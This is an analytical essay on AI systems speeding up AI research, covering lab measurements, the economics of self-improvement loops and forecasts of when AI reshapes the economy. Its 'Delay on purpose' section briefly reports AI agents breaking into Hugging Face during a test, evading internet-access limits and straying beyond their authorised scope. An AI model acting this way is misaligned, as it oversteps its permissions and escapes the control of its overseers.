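An AI company that uses its own models for research avoids most of the delays an insurer would face. It owns the technology, its staff know how to judge the results, and it can use a new model before any customer does. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes going on leave in November 2025. When he returned in late February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, and some of his colleagues had stopped writing code. They gave the work to the model and spent their time managing it and checking its output.

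Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but AI might go further and do most of the work of improving itself.

### How the loop works

People usually call this process "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree about what the term means. METR (2026) notes that some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require AI to improve itself without human help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term. They ask whether AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same.

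The loop has four steps:

1. Researchers find a better training method, so it takes less computing power to reach a given level of ability. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency.
2. The company trains a more capable model on the same computers.
3. The new model does more of the research, or does it better.
4. The company finds the next improvement sooner.

Each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one usually takes more work. The loop sustains itself only if better models add research effort faster than the problems get harder. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three terms:

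return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

When progress is steady, the return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the return is 1, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same speed.

The table gives an invented example in which the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the company adds no people or computers, and twice the effort makes research twice as fast.

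| Research effort after each doubling of efficiency | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 16 | 21 | 28 |
| 2 times as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 times as much | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

In the first row, progress slows down even though every new model is a better researcher than the last. A machine able to design better machines could lead to an intelligence explosion, but that depends on how much better each machine is at research and how quickly the problems get harder. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore wrong to write in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" lead to one.

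### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

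The ratings use a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

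Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and that companies have no standard method for such measurements. The scale could also make a modest improvement look sudden. Suppose AI did 80% of a task in February and 95% in August, and a rater counts anything above 90% as "leads". The task would move from AL3 to AL4 although AI's share had grown by only 15 percentage points. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research goes.

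OpenAI's main claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. An agent can spend eight hours on something a person would have finished in one, or would not have bothered to do, so this ratio doesn't mean that agents were doing three-quarters of the research.

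But the same post reports that agents still did very little high-level planning, and that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Researchers were each running more experiments, but they also had far more computing power than in 2025. In September, the technologist Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* examined the laboratories' own charts and interpreted the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI reports that success rates on its researchers' requests generally rose between January and July. If Naam is right about the harder work, heavier use of agents mostly shows that researchers have found more routine jobs to give them.

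AI became good at reproducing research sooner than at producing it. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the test fifteen months later. Original research has gone less well. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, draws lessons from four attempts to have large language models do research on their own, which revealed a range of weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. In a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, AI's ideas for AI research scored well against people's, though an idea that scores well can still fail when someone tries it.

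Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, and AI companies have since released stronger models. Some evidence also suggests that AI's judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of human and AI decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

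The need for human input and review now limits how much work the agents can do. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has also become a constraint at Anthropic. The same happened at the software company that doubled its output of pull requests.

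### How much faster research has become

None of these figures measures how much AI has sped up progress as a whole. Anthropic had earlier reported seeing no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. It published its results on 5 November.

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate based on Anthropic's own index of test results was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the range at 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the increase to the use of AI in research and concluded that growth in computing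 power did not explain it.

If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. This is close to Anthropic's threshold of a doubling, but it doesn't clearly contradict the company's earlier finding. It is far below what some employees reported in informal Slack polls, where they said the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. Both figures could be right, since a person who writes code twelve times as fast still has to wait for experiments, reviews and decisions.

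METR's estimate is the best outside evidence available, but readers can't check much of it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

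### Whether the loop is strong enough

The loop can double the pace without sustaining itself. Suppose the three terms multiply to 0.5. New staff and computers raise efficiency by 10%, the better models add another 5%, the next ones add 2.5%, and so on. The total approaches 20%, twice the gain without the loop, and goes no higher unless the company adds more people or computers. Laboratories have been adding both quickly. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

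Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the three terms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of tests into one score. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Doubling the efficiency of training raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so each point must raise it by at least about 15%.

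The true figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which would make research effort grow about 1.5 times with each doubling of efficiency, as in the table's first row. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so the true figure could be lower still.

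However, this average could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but published estimates vary widely. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and 9% would be enough. Gundlach and colleagues estimate growth of only 1.5 times a year for the first stage of training small models, which would raise the threshold to about 42%. The finding that the loop is too weak therefore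 depends on which estimate is closest to the truth. Laboratories could narrow the range by publishing how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI agents. Almost nothing is public about spending on agents, although OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. An AI system that produces ten times as many ideas still needs computers to test them, and about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, mostly experiments. A shortage of computers will matter less if researchers can substitute careful thought for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far this is possible, but their results were inconclusive.

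Some improvements in algorithms also work only on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computing power. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 20 adds nothing until the company gets more computers, so an automated researcher could produce excellent algorithms that nobody can use yet.

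AI could also produce a short burst of progress that ends when it runs out of things it can easily improve. The parts of training that AI can't improve then become the bottleneck. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such a system to an apple-picking robot that can reach only some of the apples. The robot clears the lower branches quickly, but people still have to pick the rest. The burst continues only if later models can improve the parts of training that earlier ones couldn't.

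There is also a slower feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more computers and data, which produce better models. This loop depends partly on customers, so slow adoption in hospitals and banks could eventually slow AI research. For now, investors fund much of the spending, and they can act on expected revenue long before customers have reorganised their work.

### Faster research does not speed up everything

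If the loop does sustain itself, AI might improve quickly at research on algorithms but more slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The loop needs only narrow capabilities. The researchers consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer.

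Tom Reed (2026) argues more fully in *The Goodhart Singularity* that other fields would lag because AI systems get good at what they can practise, and AI companies lack the data for practising most jobs. Programmers have left behind enormous amounts of code, which is the work itself, while negotiators and managers have mostly left behind descriptions and advice. A model trained on descriptions and advice can write well about a negotiation without being able to conduct one, just as a chess program would learn little from commentary alone.

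A more efficient learning method doesn't help if the data don't exist. Reed thinks simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because a model in a data centre can't tell whether simulated customers behave like real ones. It would improve its scores on tests that no longer measure the real skill. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a programming test.

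His argument is plausible for skills that depend on how particular people respond, such as selling or managing, but weaker for general learning ability. A graduate with no experience of a company's customers still learns the job in months. If automated research produced AI that learned as efficiently as people, each system would need only modest practice, and thousands of copies could share what each one learned. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow system might discover one while trying to improve its test scores, but no experiment has yet settled the question.

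If Reed is right, the usual order, in which AI becomes capable enough for a job and adoption follows after a lag, would partly reverse. Firms would have to start using AI while it was still mediocre at a job, because only their use could produce the data needed to make it good. Slow adoption would then delay AI's capabilities as well as its effects.

If he is wrong, faster research means AI reaches each threshold sooner, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the lags that follow. Suppose AI would become good enough for a certain kind of work in 2034, and firms would then need ten years to reorganise around it. If automated research moves 2034 up to 2030, the large effect comes in 2040 instead of 2044. The ten years would shrink only if AI also did much of the reorganising.

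### Delay on purpose

In 2026 AI companies also slowed down because they judged their systems unsafe. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI shut down the service its agents used in training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August, Anthropic reported that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

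On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. The restrictions held back its most capable models much more than its research as a whole. According to OpenAI's figures, the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decline, so the total fell by only about 2%.

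OpenAI then announced a broader pause after an agent got around limits on its internet access on 20 September. It said it would stop all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

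Stopping a model's release delays its economic effects because customers can't use it, but the company can still use it for research if it judges that safe. Restricting internal use slows AI's contribution to AI research. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a model can be capable enough for a job but not reliable enough to be allowed to act on its own.

Pauses by individual companies have not stopped the industry's progress. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in the same year as the pauses. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index of AI ability, while OpenAI was limiting GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for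 companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A mandatory delay for all the leading companies could last much longer than the 2026 pauses, which lasted weeks or months, and its length would depend on political decisions that can't be predicted from the history of earlier technologies.

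## How forecasters turn the comparison into dates

Forecasters who know the same history can give dates for transformative AI that are decades apart. Some expect AI to have a lag similar to those of steam, electricity and computing. Others think those lags came from limits that a capable enough AI wouldn't have, so they focus on when AI will become that capable. People also compare forecasts of different events, such as an AI that can do a researcher's job and a rise in economic growth, as if they were forecasts of the same event.

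### Reasons to expect decades

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, uses the comparison most directly. His *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (the title abbreviates "general-purpose technology") begins with the internet boom of the late 1990s, when many people claimed that the old economic rules no longer applied. Economists replied that earlier general-purpose technologies had taken decades to have large effects. Hanson thinks the economists were right, because the internet's big effects came much later than enthusiasts had predicted.

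He also counts four cycles since 1900 in which share prices and excitement about automation rose together. Three ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the fourth to end soon. He concludes that AI will take decades to noticeably affect GDP growth or the share of people who work, and that he can know this without following the technical details.

Ignoring a technology's details keeps a forecaster from being misled by impressive demonstrations, but it also discards useful information. In 1850, someone who knew only that general-purpose technologies spread slowly could have predicted that steamships would take decades to replace sail. They would also have needed to follow engines' coal consumption to guess that steam would win the Atlantic grain trade long before the voyage to California. Four cycles are also a small sample, and the end of the fourth is itself a prediction.

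Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business, accepts the historical pattern but expects generative AI to be quicker, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that adding economic value takes far more than easy access and use, and that many who have tried have found it hard. The surveys of ordinary firms mostly support Hanson so far, since AI use has spread much faster than measured gains.

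*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a mechanism as well as a historical pattern. It divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor. Next, early users try the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt.

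A method that does well in tests may not work as a product. Second Thoughts recounts that a sepsis-prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The same article compares the chess program AlphaZero, which surpassed every human player after three hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads.

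Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of the later stages in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12%. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

Another of their examples is less helpful to their case. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to think, and use rose dramatically. The slow adoption was partly due to an awkward menu, which OpenAI could fix in one release, but it can't change a hospital's liability rules that way.

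Because the speed limits lie outside the technology, Narayanan and Kapoor don't think people should judge their view by how good a particular model is. They predict that 2027 will look much like 2025, but they won't describe 2035 or 2045, which they say depend on choices people haven't made yet. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In May 2026, they used the same limits to argue in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that rapid, widespread job losses were unlikely.

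*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts much of this but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and doesn't reveal how large AI's effects will eventually be. Its author would compare AI with smartphones and social media, which took off within years, and doubts that electricity is a useful comparison, because electricity helped people act on their ideas while AI can do the thinking. Yet the author concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

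Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects modest growth for a different reason, which would apply even if firms adopted AI immediately. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he points out that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to become a larger part of the economy, which economists call the Baumol–Bowen cost disease.

Suppose half of all spending goes to things that AI helps to produce. Productivity in that half rises by 10% a year, productivity in the other half never rises, and people keep buying the same relative quantities of each. The economy grows by 4.8% in the first year. But the things AI helps to produce get cheaper, so a growing share of spending goes to everything else. Growth falls to 2.6% in the eleventh year and 1.2% in the twenty-first, even though AI keeps improving at the same rate.

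Cowen expects government, universities and other subsidised sectors to be among those slow to adopt AI. He also expects people to become the bottleneck wherever AI has to work with them, so most of a better model's extra intelligence would be wasted there.

He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a later talk in which he gave a similar estimate, with growth rising from about 2% to about 2.5%. After thirty years the economy would be 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, but no single year would stand out as the year AI's effects arrived. The estimate depends on the slow sectors staying slow. If people could get good teaching or medical advice from AI without a university or clinic, the slow half of the economy would shrink even if those institutions didn't change.

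### Whether slow uptake means missing ability

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, rejects the common explanation that AI has had small effects outside programming because technology takes a long time to spread. He calls this "cope", an excuse for models that still can't do most jobs. He quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled and experienced immigrants can join an economy immediately. Byrnes says that however they do it, artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do it too.

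Patel thinks that such an AI would be easier to bring into a firm than a person. It could read all of the firm's messages and files within minutes. Hiring people is risky because employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, but a firm could run another copy of an AI that had already done the job well.

Patel thinks today's models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel replies that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their work, which differs between laboratories and from day to day. He also notes that AI companies pay experts to help teach models to use particular programs, which would be pointless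 if the companies expected to soon have a model that could learn them by itself.

Byrnes disagrees with most economists about which history is relevant. He thinks of advanced AI as a large number of new workers rather than as equipment, so he thinks the lags of steam engines and electric motors don't apply. Economists' own account of population growth is that when births or immigration add people, demand and production both rise for almost everything. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes tells them to replace "humans" with "AGIs" in that account.

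The comparison with immigrants is a good answer to the claim that firms can't absorb anything new quickly. But "immediately" is too strong even for immigrants, since many countries make skilled foreign doctors requalify before they can practise. An AI doctor would probably wait longer. Unlike an AI, an immigrant can also sign a contract and take the blame for a mistake. Immigrants usually fill existing jobs, so hiring them doesn't require firms to reorganize, whereas the largest gains from electricity came when factories changed how they worked.

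Part of this disagreement is about when AI crosses the threshold and the lag begins. Suppose a model comes out in 2028, firms need ten years to fit it into their work, and the large effect comes in 2038. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that AI was capable in 2028 and had a ten-year lag. Patel might say that AI wasn't capable until 2037, when a model arrived that could fit itself into firms' work within a year. They would agree about 2038 but give different advice, because the first account implies that firms should start reorganising now and the second implies that they can wait for a better model.

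### Patel's revenue test

Patel also argues from revenue. By his estimate, knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would pay trillions for AI that could do the same work. In December 2025 he wrote that AI companies' revenue was about ten thousand times too low.

This exaggerated the gap even then. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, an assumption within his range, one ten-thousandth of that is $3 billion. OpenAI alone reached annualised revenue of over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, "OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says"). The wages were about 1,500 times OpenAI's revenue, a little over three orders of magnitude.

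The gap has since narrowed further. In August 2026, Reuters reported in "Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says" that Anthropic had passed that level by the end of July. In September, Axios published "OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B", which relied on unnamed sources. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualized revenue was about $135 billion, and $30 trillion is about 220 times that. Annualized figures project recent sales over a full year, so neither company has earned that much in twelve months.

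Patel expected AI models to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and two companies seem to have passed the first hundred billion about four years early. This supports his claim that customers pay quickly for AI they find useful. It fits less well with his claim about what AI models lack, because customers spent this money on models that, by his account, can't learn on the job.

Revenue depends on price as well as ability, so the remaining gap doesn't measure how much ability AI still lacks. If AI did a third of all knowledge work, a share that people would have been paid $10 trillion to do, and competition pushed its price down to 1% of those wages, AI companies would earn only $100 billion. Patel expects competition between them to stay fierce. At such a low price, firms would probably want far more work done than that third, but nobody knows how much more.

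### Waiting for a model that needs no fitting in

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that slow uptake might end abruptly. He calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and he imagines "drop-in remote workers" that use a computer as an employee would (*Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*). He expects that fitting weaker models into a firm will take so much work that many firms won't have finished before drop-in workers are available. Those firms will then skip the weaker models and adopt the stronger one at once, so the economic gains could come in a jump.

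It can make sense for a firm to skip fitting today's model into its work if a drop-in worker will soon make that effort obsolete. In an invented example, a firm spends $10 million and two years on the fitting, which then saves $6 million a year until the drop-in worker arrives. If it arrives three years from now, the firm saves $6 million and loses $4 million overall. If it arrives five years from now, the firm saves $18 million and comes out $8 million ahead. The firm breaks even if the drop-in worker arrives in about three years and eight months.

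Low adoption could mean that firms expect something better soon, but the evidence for this is weak, because firms' use of AI keeps rising. A firm that skips today's AI tools also has to be right about when the drop-in worker will arrive, because it loses another year of savings for each year it waits.

A drop-in AI worker could be hard to adopt even if it needed little technical integration, because it would also need a firm's passwords, files and authority to act. Employers give these to new staff within days because they can rely on contracts, courts and long experience of how people behave. Few banks would give the same access to a model as unreliable as the one OpenAI shelved in 2026.

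### From a time horizon to a date

A time horizon offers one way to put a date on a threshold. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. In May 2026 the 80% time horizon stood at 3.1 hours. Suppose that AI becomes good enough for most office work when it can complete a month's work, or 167 hours, with the same success rate. The number of doublings needed is

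log₂(167 / 3.1) ≈ 5.75

This takes 23 months if the doubling time is four months, and 40 months if it is seven. Forecasters then add the lag to get the date of the large effect. Europe's weather centre took about two years to put machine learning into its regular service, and steam took roughly ten to thirty years to spread through British factories once the engines were good enough.

| Doubling time | Threshold | Effect after a 2-year lag | After 10 years | After 30 years |
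|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | April 2028 | April 2030 | April 2038 | April 2058 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | September 2031 | September 2039 | September 2059 |

The choice of lag moves the effect by 28 years, compared with 17 months for the choice of doubling time. Even the eight years between a two-year lag and a ten-year lag are enough for 24 doublings at the faster rate. Raising the threshold would cause the same delay only if it required tasks about 17 million times as long as a work-month.

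The work-month threshold is an assumption, and nobody has shown that office work changes at that point. A threshold of a 40-hour week would bring the date forward by 8 to 14 months, and a 2,000-hour year would push it back by 14 to 25. The required reliability could matter more. A model with an 80% success rate fails one task in five, and many employers would want it to fail only one in a hundred. If the 99% horizon is a hundredth as long as the 80% horizon (an invented ratio), reaching the same threshold at 99% reliability would take another 6.6 doublings, or 27 to 47 months.

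The trend may not continue either. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for the 50% horizon since 2024, down from about seven months over 2019–2025. The UK AI Security Institute's "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026) estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. AI research done by AI could shorten the doubling time, and a shortage of computing power or useful training data could lengthen it. If the doubling time starts at four months and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, AI reaches a horizon of one work-month after 37 months, instead of 23 at a constant four months. If progress stops at a horizon of 40 hours, AI never reaches a work-month, so the length of the lag doesn't matter.

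Measuring the horizon will also get harder. METR warned in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) that its tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours, so it would need new tasks to tell whether a model had reached 167 hours.

The tasks are mostly in software, and *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) cautions that the trend may not extend to work that involves acting in the physical world or collecting data from it. Even if robots improved as fast as AI models, factories would still have to build them. Test results may also be a poor guide to performance in office work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is weak evidence that it can practise law, because the exam mostly tests knowledge that a language model can recall.

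Adding a lag to a threshold also assumes that firms do nothing until the threshold is reached. If they spend the three years before it organizing their records and training staff, they will have less to do afterwards. The surveys suggest that some large firms are already doing this.

### Thresholds spread out or close together

The calculation uses a single threshold for office work, but real work has many, and their spacing affects whether change comes steadily or suddenly.

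Suppose there are 100 kinds of work, with thresholds ranging from one-minute tasks to tasks that take almost nine working years. That range covers 20 doublings, or 80 months at the faster rate. If the thresholds are evenly spread, AI becomes good enough for five kinds of work with each doubling, or 15 a year. If 80 of the thresholds instead lie within two doublings, AI improving at the same rate becomes good enough for all 80 kinds of work in eight months, after years in which little seemed to happen.

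Lags can preserve this jump or remove it:

| | Every lag is 10 years | Lags range evenly from 2 to 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread thresholds | Large effects in 15 kinds of work a year | At most about 6 a year |
| Clustered thresholds | Large effects in 80 kinds of work within eight months | At most about 6 a year |

With equal lags, the clustered thresholds produce the same jump ten years later. With varied lags, someone watching the economy could hardly tell whether the thresholds had been clustered. A sudden change in the economy therefore requires thresholds that are close together and lags of similar length. Past technologies met neither condition well. Steam's thresholds were spread over more than a century and a half, and industries varied widely in how long they took to adopt it.

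AI's thresholds might cluster because many jobs need the same ability that AI still lacks. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* suggests this ability is adaptability. When a machine takes over a job, people move to jobs that nobody has automated yet, but they can't keep doing this once AI learns the new jobs faster than they do. The article compares this with an epidemic, where a small change in the infection rate can determine whether cases shrink or grow. If each infected person infects 0.9 others, 1,000 cases shrink to about 120 after twenty rounds, while at 1.1 others they grow to about 6,700.

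The same article also explains how AI might escape these lags. In its scenario, 10,000 robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and double their number every year, and later every six months, reaching ten trillion by 2075. They can grow this fast partly because they don't have to wait for permits or for people to retrain. Second Thoughts mentions a more ordinary possibility, that new companies or lightly regulated countries could build themselves around AI and outcompete slower ones. But the Ceres article expects AI to become more adaptable than people in "a matter of decades" and calls predictions of massive change within a few years unrealistic.

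Patel gives another reason for clustering. The best people in a field produce a large share of its value, and the leading models are about equally capable at any given time. AI might therefore add little value until it matches the best people, and then add a great deal at once. However, he expects learning on the job, the ability he thinks matters most, to arrive gradually, so even a single missing ability would produce many small thresholds. He expects one company to make partial progress, the others to copy it soon afterwards, and human-level learning to take another five to ten years.

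### What each forecast is dating

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies develop superintelligence in 2027. The group mostly forecasts capability. In its "Q1 2026 Timelines Update" (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the current doubling time of the horizon at 4 to 4.5 months.

Daniel Kokotajlo's record shows why being right about AI's capabilities may not be enough to predict its social effects. In 2021 he wrote an essay predicting what AI would be like in 2026. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but says that those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. One essay by one forecaster isn't much evidence, and the critics citing it have a rival theory. Still, this mixed record is what one would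 expect if capability follows measurable trends and its effects depend on what millions of people decide to do.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good records as forecasters, has asked about both. In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), its expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date is for the capability itself, so any lag would come after it.

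The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030, but their median forecast for US economic growth was only about 2.5% a year. Some cited the long lags seen with electricity, cars and personal computers, and others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants.

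The economists also gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even then, their median forecast was growth of 3.5% a year, which the United States last averaged over a decade in 1992–2001. That growth would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast. They also expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, and AI to cause about half of the decline.

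Lags alone don't easily explain that forecast. If AI could run companies in 2030, a twenty-year lag would be over by 2050. Economists who still expect growth of 3.5% must therefore expect a longer lag, bottlenecks that persist after firms have adapted, or other problems that cancel part of the gain. They weren't confident, though, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects remote work to be fully automated around 2045. This date is harder to classify because it is a capability date if it means that AI could do all such work, but already includes an adoption lag if it means that AI actually does the work.

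| Forecast | Event | Capability or effect | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence in an AI company | Capability | 2027 |
| Aschenbrenner | AI can do an AI researcher's work | Capability | Plausible by 2027 |
| Patel | AI can fully automate 95% of knowledge jobs | Capability | 2035–2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Capability | 2050 |
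| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Unclear | About 2045 |
| Hanson | Visible change in GDP growth or employment | Effect | Decades away |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative economic effects | Effect | Decades away |
| Cowen | Faster economic growth | Effect | Half a point a year, no date |
| Forecasting Research Institute's economists | Economic growth | Effect | 2.5% a year, or 3.5% if AI progress is rapid |

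Some forecasts that sound opposed are compatible. Aschenbrenner could be right that AI will be able to do a researcher's work by 2027, and Cowen could be right that growth will rise by half a percentage point, because Cowen says his estimate doesn't depend on pessimism about AI models. In that case, Aschenbrenner would still be wrong that firms will adopt a drop-in worker at once. Slow adoption can't explain the gap between *AI 2027* and the panel's date of 2050, because both forecasts are about when AI will be capable enough. Different definitions account for some of the gap, but the rest is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve, which the history of adoption can't settle.
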